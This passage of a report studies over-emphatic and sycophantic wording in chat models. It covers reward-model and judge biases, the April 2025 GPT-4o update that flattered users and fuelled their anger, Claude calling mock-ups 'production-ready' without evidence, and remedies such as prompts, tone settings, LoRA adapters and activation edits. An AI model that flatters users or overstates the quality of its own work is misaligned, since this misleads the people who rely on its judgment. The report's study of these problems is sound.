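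Arena now uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes to give new models a provisional score within an hour, before anyone has voted on them. For models released after April 2026, the provisional and final rankings had a correlation above 0.98. The more closely the reward model matches voters' preferences, the more likely its scores are to reflect any preference for enthusiasm.

### Which faults do reward models prefer?

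In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models, which developers use to train chat models, match people's preferences or exaggerate them. They looked at length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one so that it had more of that feature. Because rewriting can also introduce accidental changes, they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

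They then gave the pairs to four reward models and to three general models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models preferred the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time. People also liked lists, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, disagreement averaged 39.4 per cent.

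People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the general models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore end up with a more flattering chat model.

Part of the cause may be the examples that the reward models learned from. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices in that data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. This preference is about as slight as the one in the earlier training calculation, but here the reward models amplified it before any chat model learned from them.

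Emphasis was not among the five features, but the sycophancy pairs contained some of it. In the sample pair about exercise, the plain answer has nine words and the sycophantic one has 24. The sycophantic answer praises an "insightful question" and says "It's truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". A judge who chose it might have liked the praise, the length or the intensifiers. The sample pair for length has a similar problem, because the longer answer adds new details, such as exercising for 30 minutes a day.

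Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models on extra comparisons in which an answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the models already favoured sycophantic answers less than people did and the extra training widened the gap. A developer would need to find out how much emphasis people prefer before using this method to reduce it.

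### Confidence and warmth

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, separated more features of style. They had GPT-4o write answers to 24 prompts, many of them about values such as family and religion, and rewrite them in 16 styles. The styles covered every combination of four choices: verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or unconfident, and warm or cold. They could therefore compare a warm answer with a cold one that matched it in the other three ways. Six models, including two dedicated reward models, then chose between pairs of answers.

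Without information about the user, most of the models preferred answers that were verbose, cold and hard to read, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. The evidence on confidence is less clear, because Ghate and colleagues single out GPT-4.1 Mini for favouring confident answers when they present the results, but later write that five of the six models tended to favour them.

The reward models in this study tended to score cold answers above warm ones, which makes it harder to blame reward models in general for gushing prose. Arena's voters, by contrast, liked enthusiasm. The topics may explain some of the difference, since an excited answer about religious belief could seem out of place.

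Of the four features, confidence is the easiest to mistake for emphasis, but a hedged sentence can still exaggerate, as in "the program may have run a staggering 12% faster." Emphasis is also separate from warmth, since changing "I'm sorry, it missed the target" to "it catastrophically missed the target" adds exaggeration but makes the answer colder.

In other trials, Ghate and colleagues gave the models a profile of the user's values and preferred style. The best model chose the right answer less than 75 per cent of the time when the profile was complete, but more than 99 per cent when it contained only the relevant preferences. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the preferred style, all six models favoured the second. So the models could recognise these differences in wording, at least when the user's preference was easy to find.

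### Praise that is also over-intense

Praise can be both sycophantic and over-intense, as it was in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users shared examples of extravagant approval, including one in which ChatGPT called it genius to sell excrement on a stick, a plan the user had meant as a joke. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

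A test for sycophancy would vary the user's attitude to the joke plan. If ChatGPT praised the plan only when the user seemed proud of it, the praise would be sycophantic. To test for over-intensity, the plan's quality would be varied instead, to check whether ChatGPT's description changed from "genius" to "good" to "poor" as the plan got worse.

Reducing sycophancy can leave over-emphasis in place, and vice versa. A model trained to reject bad plans might call the stick business "an unmitigated disaster" when "this is unlikely to sell" would do. A model trained to avoid superlatives might say "this is a good plan" about the same business, which is calm and brief but still sycophantic. OpenAI also found that the updated model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. A model can do that without praising anyone, so counting compliments would miss some sycophancy.

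### When exaggeration becomes a false claim

Over-intensity and overconfidence overlap when a reader takes an exaggeration literally. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the evidence. For example, a summary might change "the drug lowered blood pressure in this trial" to "the drug lowers blood pressure", or turn a finding into a recommendation.

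DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models as for human writers. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation more likely.

None of this requires emphatic wording. "The drug lowers blood pressure" contains no intensifiers, so an editor who deleted them all would leave it unchanged. In the sorting program example, the equivalent mistake is to change "ran 12% faster in the test" to "is 12% faster", which extends one result to every computer. A sentence can also be too emphatic without being too general. "The drug dramatically lowered blood pressure in this trial" limits the claim to the trial, but "dramatically" is too strong if the average fall was tiny.

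Readers can discount an exaggeration more easily when the facts are beside it. They can ignore the adjective in "a staggering 12% faster" and rely on the figure. But if the model writes only "a staggering improvement in speed", they have to guess, and someone who guesses that the program is now twice as fast has been misled by the adjective alone.

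## Ways to reduce it and what they change

A user who finds a chat model too emphatic can ask for plainer wording, change a setting or have the model rewrite its draft. Developers can also change the model itself. Most of the published measurements cover only one device, corrective contrast, and come from small tests.

### A one-line instruction

Boggia tested the cheapest remedy in Italian. Three sizes of Claude wrote on four topics in each of three genres, once from a neutral prompt and once from the same prompt with an extra line. The line told the model to write affirmatively and avoid denying one thing in order to present a grander one. This produced 72 texts, half of them with the instruction. A program then counted corrective contrasts per 10,000 words:

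| Genre | Neutral prompt | With the instruction | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

Each row compares 12 texts with 12 others, and the result for promotional texts could easily be due to chance. Only the result for essays would stay statistically significant after a strict correction for running three tests.

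After the instruction, the two larger models stopped using corrective contrast altogether, while the smallest only halved its use. Boggia says that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate, which is about 14 uses per 10,000 words in speeches and 12 in essays. But that describes the average of the three models, and probably none of them wrote at that rate. If their texts were about equally long, the smallest model must still have used corrective contrast about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches, more than twice the human rate.

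The instruction also named the patterns that the program counted. A model that switched from corrective contrasts to superlatives would have scored just as well.

Instructions seem to work less well in long sessions. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who in 2026 filled the file of standing instructions that the model reads with rules against the word "load-bearing", yet it kept appearing. Jadhav concludes that only a new model can remove a trained habit. The Italian test suggests that this is too pessimistic, since a one-line instruction eliminated corrective contrast from the larger models' texts. But those texts were separate pieces of writing, and a programming session can go on for hours. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) also reports that instructions struggle to keep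 a style consistent over extended conversations. Users whose rules worked had no reason to complain, so the complaints don't show how often such rules fail.

### Choosing or rewriting a draft

A user can also correct the text after the model has written it. In one of Boggia's tests, a model wrote six versions of each text and the program kept the one with the fewest corrective contrasts. The average rate fell from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. In another test, a second pass rewrote each draft in affirmative statements, and the program then found no corrective contrasts. These figures are rough because each genre had only two prompts.

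Boggia regards choosing among drafts as the gentlest method, because the model wrote the chosen text without being told to avoid anything. However, in a hand-checked sample, the first version of the program that counts corrective contrasts found only about half of the genuine ones. Picking the draft with the lowest count therefore partly favours drafts whose contrasts the program misses.

A rewriting instruction could also target how much emphasis varies between sentences. For the library notice, a user might ask the model to keep the sentence about the broken lift emphatic and make the others plain. Boggia did not test such an instruction.

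### ChatGPT's tone settings

In December 2025, OpenAI added settings to ChatGPT for warmth, enthusiasm, headings and lists, and emoji. Users can set each to "More", "Default" or "Less". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, OpenAI said the settings change the model's tone and style but not its abilities, and that they probably work as an extension of users' custom instructions. If so, choosing "Less" is much like adding a line to the prompt.

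OpenAI does not appear to have published any measurement of the effect of ChatGPT's enthusiasm settings. When they came out, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* said it was not clear how much difference they would make. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, gives sample answers to a request for job interview tips. The more enthusiastic answer begins "Nice—interview prep is one of those things that pays off fast", while the less enthusiastic one begins "Interview preparation is generally improved by researching the company".

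The second answer is free of hype but stiff. It no longer addresses the reader, and "generally" weakens advice that hardly anyone would dispute. The sample for the setting that reduces headings and lists is equally calm but better, because it gives the reader both an instruction and a reason: "Research the company so you can speak specifically about why the role fits."

None of these settings directly controls emphasis. "This is the single most critical step" is neither warm nor especially enthusiastic, so a model might still write it with warmth and enthusiasm both set to "Less". A setting that tones down every sentence equally also leaves the differences in emphasis between sentences unchanged. To measure the effect, a tester could send the same hundred requests at each setting and have readers score the sentences in the replies for emphasis.

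### Published rules on style

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default conversational style, which can vary, as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to avoid subjective terms when it should be objective, unless it is quoting or citing a source. Where there is no real dispute, the model should answer directly and without "excessive qualifications". These rules are meant to prevent bias, but following them would also remove some emphatic adjectives.

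One of the sample answers OpenAI marks as wrong is about Tiananmen Square. The user asks for the square's story, and the answer describes it as "one of cultural and historical significance" and the square as a symbol of unity and pride, without mentioning the 1989 massacre. OpenAI objects that the answer evades the question. Claims of significance replace the information the user asked for, much as puffery did in the Wikipedia articles.

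OpenAI approves of other emphatic answers. When a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, the approved answer begins "Absolutely!" and calls the celebration "a meaningful way to honor history". Some enthusiasm is reasonable because the user wanted reassurance, but a model trained on such examples would not learn to use emphasis sparingly.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the August 2026 changes, which cover teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, among other things. The summary does not mention emphasis.

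Jadhav compares what Anthropic asks of Claude with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation: say as much as necessary and no more, say only what you have grounds for, be relevant, and be clear. Users have reported Claude breaking several of them. It called interface mock-ups "production-ready" without evidence, and it described so many things as "load-bearing", including functions and paragraphs, that the metaphor no longer distinguished anything. Following Grice's maxims would rule out much over-intense prose, but a model asked to follow them may not do so.

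### A LoRA adapter

Developers can change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the existing weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Suppose part of a network is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million in all. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, one of 4,000 by 32 and the other of 32 by 4,000, which together contain only 256,000 weights:

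new weights = old weights + α × (first thin grid × second thin grid)

The factor α sets the adapter's strength. At 0, the model writes as it did without the adapter, and at 1 the adapter has its full effect. A developer can also remove the adapter.

Boggia trained adapters on pairs of passages in which one used corrective contrast and the other made the same point plainly. The plain version of "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" was "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change".

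Boggia's first attempt used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better passage in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. After training on 570 pairs, the model ranked them well, but its use of corrective contrast in new Italian texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. In the second attempt, Boggia trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate the plain passages from 797 pairs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. Boggia credits the change of method, but the second adapter also had more training examples and matrices twice as wide, either of which may have helped.

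Nearly eliminating the device took the model below the human rate, so Boggia tried weaker settings. At each setting, the model wrote 12 texts in each genre:

| α | Speeches | Argumentative texts | Promotional texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

No single setting suits both argument and speeches. At 0.75, the rate for argument is very close to the human figure of 12. Speeches would reach their human rate of 14 at about 0.4, but the rate for argument would still be near 38. The rate for promotional texts jumps at 0.25. This may be because a weak adapter can make a habit worse before it makes it better, as Boggia suggests, or it may be chance, since there were only two promotional prompts.

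The human figures are also shaky. The one for argument comes from a single author, the eighteenth-century writer Cesare Beccaria, and the one for speeches from a small set of old orations. If the shares of genuine finds from the earlier check on Italian texts apply here, the corrected figures for argument are:

human writing: 12 × 0.17 ≈ 2

the model at α = 0.75: 12.3 × 0.82 ≈ 10

On these figures, the setting that seemed to match human writing would still produce five times as many corrective contrasts as human writers do. The same doubt applies to the claim that a one-line instruction restores the human rate. The evidence for the large reductions is stronger because it comes from comparing model texts with each other.

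Boggia read the adapter's outputs and found them coherent, but did not measure whether the adapter had changed their meaning. The adapter has also not been tried on a large commercial model.

### Editing a single direction

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. We can picture this list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Xu and Sheng tested whether a writing style corresponds to one direction in that space.

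They gave models 10,000 harmless requests twice, once with an instruction to write in a certain style and once without it. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction for each layer, and GPT-4 chose the one that worked best. They then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken whatever the layers wrote in that direction:

new weights = old weights ± α × (the part of the old weights that writes in the style direction)

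If a layer would have added 3 units in the "poetic" direction, strengthening that direction with an α of 1.2 raises the amount to 6.6, and weakening it with an α of 1 reduces the amount to 0. This method requires no further training and no instruction that takes up space in the conversation.

Xu and Sheng averaged the results for Llama 3 8B over eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. They used GPT-4 to judge the quality of the answers and whether they were in the right style.

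| Method | Quality (out of 10) | Answers in the right style |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.89 | 0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Preference training | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit with α = 1 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Edit with the best α | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edit, then preference training | 7.95 | 96% |

In Xu and Sheng's averages, the edit scored slightly below the instruction on both quality and how reliably it produced the style, although they write that it matched the instruction on quality and was much more reliable. With two styles at once, 92 to 95 per cent of the edited model's answers had the right style, compared with 75 per cent for an instruction. The method is sensitive to α, since the result was poor at 1 and the best values were between 1.1 and 1.4.

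The edit also lowered scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning by up to 1.2 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, both Llama and Qwen lost about 3.4 points. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edited models were slightly more likely to state unverified claims confidently. A developer using the method to reduce exaggeration would need to check that it did not make the model overconfident.

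Adding a direction to a model can also introduce unwanted habits. Xu and Sheng added a "pessimistic" direction to a model that describes pictures. Before the edit, it described a red stop sign on a street corner. Afterward, it wrote "A stop sign stands quietly at the edge of the street" and described a history "whispered only in lanterns and wind". The new description is hardly pessimistic, but it closely resembles the quiet, ghostly prose that Sam Kriss complained about.

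Xu and Sheng did not test emphasis. Boggia proposes comparing activations for emphatic and plain passages to find a direction for corrective contrast, then subtracting it, but has not tried this. The method would probably also make important sentences plainer, because it subtracts the same direction everywhere. Xu and Sheng consider it a weakness that preference training teaches a model to use a style selectively, but writers need to use emphasis selectively.

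### GPT-5.3 Instant and later models

When it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI said that it had cut back on "unnecessary proclamations" and phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." It called the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant "cringe", a term that SiliconANGLE (2026) noted it did not define. OpenAI gave percentages for the reduction in factual errors but none for tone. Its announcement does include answers by both models to the same prompts, so it is possible to count what remained:

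| Feature | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts using "just", as in "isn't just X, it's Y" (baseball and dating) | 4 | 4 |
| Announcements of candour, importance or surprise (dating) | 3 | 3 |
| Reassurances that the user is not at fault (dating) | 2 | 3 |
| Offers beginning "If you want" (baseball and dating) | 2 | 2 |
| Emoji (all published answers) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate length (baseball and dating) | 730 words | 950 words |

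The first row excludes "it's not just you" because the phrase doesn't replace the description it denies with a grander one. The rate of these contrasts fell from about 5.5 to 4.2 per 1,000 words because the newer answers are longer. This is a modest improvement in a tiny sample, and OpenAI chose the examples to show the new model at its best.

Some of the wording became plainer. The new dating answer replaced "uniquely challenging" with the claim that relationships are harder to form in San Francisco than in many other cities, and changed "The Gender Imbalance Is Real" to "The gender and personality imbalance". The new poem about the postman no longer had a corrective contrast. But the dating answer still included "here's a real question", and the baseball answer still said that the signing "isn't just about the Dodgers getting better". An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE praised OpenAI for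 making responses shorter, yet the new dating answer is about 40 per cent longer than the old one.

Thirteen days later, OpenAI updated the model to reduce what its release notes call "teaser-style phrasing", including "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In May 2026 the company revised the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, promising more natural conversation and fewer long or bullet-heavy responses. 9to5Mac reports that a later version of GPT-5.6 Sol, tuned for everyday conversation, gives more direct answers with tighter formatting.

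With GPT-6, the focus seems to have shifted to appearance, judging by the title of Wheatley (2026), *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*. OpenAI's descriptions of these updates do not include counts of emphatic wording. In independent counts, Druck found that GPT models' word choice was moving away from human writing while Claude's was moving closer.

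### Substitution

Users who complain about one phrase may soon complain about another. Jadhav describes this pattern in Claude Code. In July 2025, the tool asked a user whether to delete part of a program. The user typed "Yes please", and Claude replied "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim. A website began to count the phrase, and in September Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. By the new year, users were complaining about other words.

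The next overused word was "load-bearing". One user counted it 0.5 times per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 times in Opus 4.7, and people were still reporting it in Opus 5. A single user's count is weak evidence for a 24-fold increase, but Jadhav considers the complaints consistent enough to show that its use jumped.

Models began overusing "load-bearing" after "You're absolutely right!", but one habit may not have replaced the other, since "You're absolutely right!" flatters the user and "load-bearing" makes a point sound important. New training could have introduced "load-bearing" even if the earlier habit had never existed.

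True substitution can happen without any new training. Suppose that a model ends 40 per cent of its answers with a corrective contrast, 20 per cent with a superlative and 40 per cent plainly. A developer blocks the contrast, and the model chooses between the other two endings in the same proportions as before:

superlative endings: 20 / (20 + 40) ≈ 33 per cent

Superlatives have become much more common, although the model's preference between the two remaining endings has not changed. The remedy has still reduced emphatic endings from 60 to 33 per cent of answers. Anyone who counted only corrective contrasts would wrongly think that the problem had disappeared.

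Boggia describes lowering the probability of tokens that often begin a corrective contrast, such as "not just", but warns that a model can easily get round this by paraphrasing. Removing the incentive for a habit, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the reward that had favoured mentions of goblins, should be more reliable than blocking particular words. In Graphite's figures for GPT-6 Astra, Druck found far fewer em dashes than in human writing but many more corrective phrases, so a developer should check for several devices at once.

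### Overcorrection

A developer can also remove too much emphasis. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, critics often said it lacked warmth, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that users had become attached to ChatGPT's personality and "openly rebelled" when it changed. OpenAI responded in November with *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which it described as warmer, and in January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

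In February, OpenAI changed direction and made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone", an update Sam Altman called "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. The announcement about "cringe" followed three weeks later. Within seven months, OpenAI had responded to complaints both that its models were too cold and that they were overbearing.

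Both complaints can be fair, since warmth and emphasis can vary separately. A developer who reduces them together may remove sympathy that users like as well as unwanted drama.

Boggia's adapter shows the same danger for a single rhetorical device. At full strength, it removed corrective contrast from speeches entirely, although speakers sometimes need it, as Shakespeare's Brutus does when he explains why he killed Caesar: "Not that I loved Caesar less, but that I loved Rome more."

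### The human rate or a plain default

Boggia argues that developers should match the human rate for each genre. A correction that suits a keynote speech would be out of place in a hospital discharge summary, so no single rate can be right for both. Boggia also proposes a score for how far a model is from these human rates. The score is calculated by taking the logarithm of the model's rate divided by the human rate for each genre, ignoring the sign, and averaging the results. Using a device twice as often as people do therefore counts as the same size of error as using it half as often.

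Under this target, Boggia's English figures give an error of 0.81 for the models' overuse of corrective contrasts in speeches and 1.84 for their underuse in informal answers. The largest correction would therefore be to use about six times as many in informal answers. Few people who are tired of the device would want that, and false alarms may account for most of the gap.

The rate at which people use a phrase is also an average over many writers with different favourites. A model that used "here's the twist" as often as the average person would still use it with all its users, who could tire of it.

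A plain default avoids these problems because it needs no human baseline. Users who want a rousing speech can ask for one, and they know better than the model which point to emphasise. Users' complaints that GPT-5 was cold are a reason for caution, although plain wording can be warm. A more serious objection is that some users won't know what to emphasise. Someone asking about two medicines may not realise that taking them together is dangerous, so a plain default has to allow strong warnings.

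For ordinary questions, a plain default that allows emphatic warnings seems better than matching the average rate of emphasis in human writing. The human rate is more useful when someone asks for a genre such as a eulogy or an advertisement, where complete plainness would be a fault. With either target, developers would also have to check where the emphasis falls, because a rate doesn't measure that.
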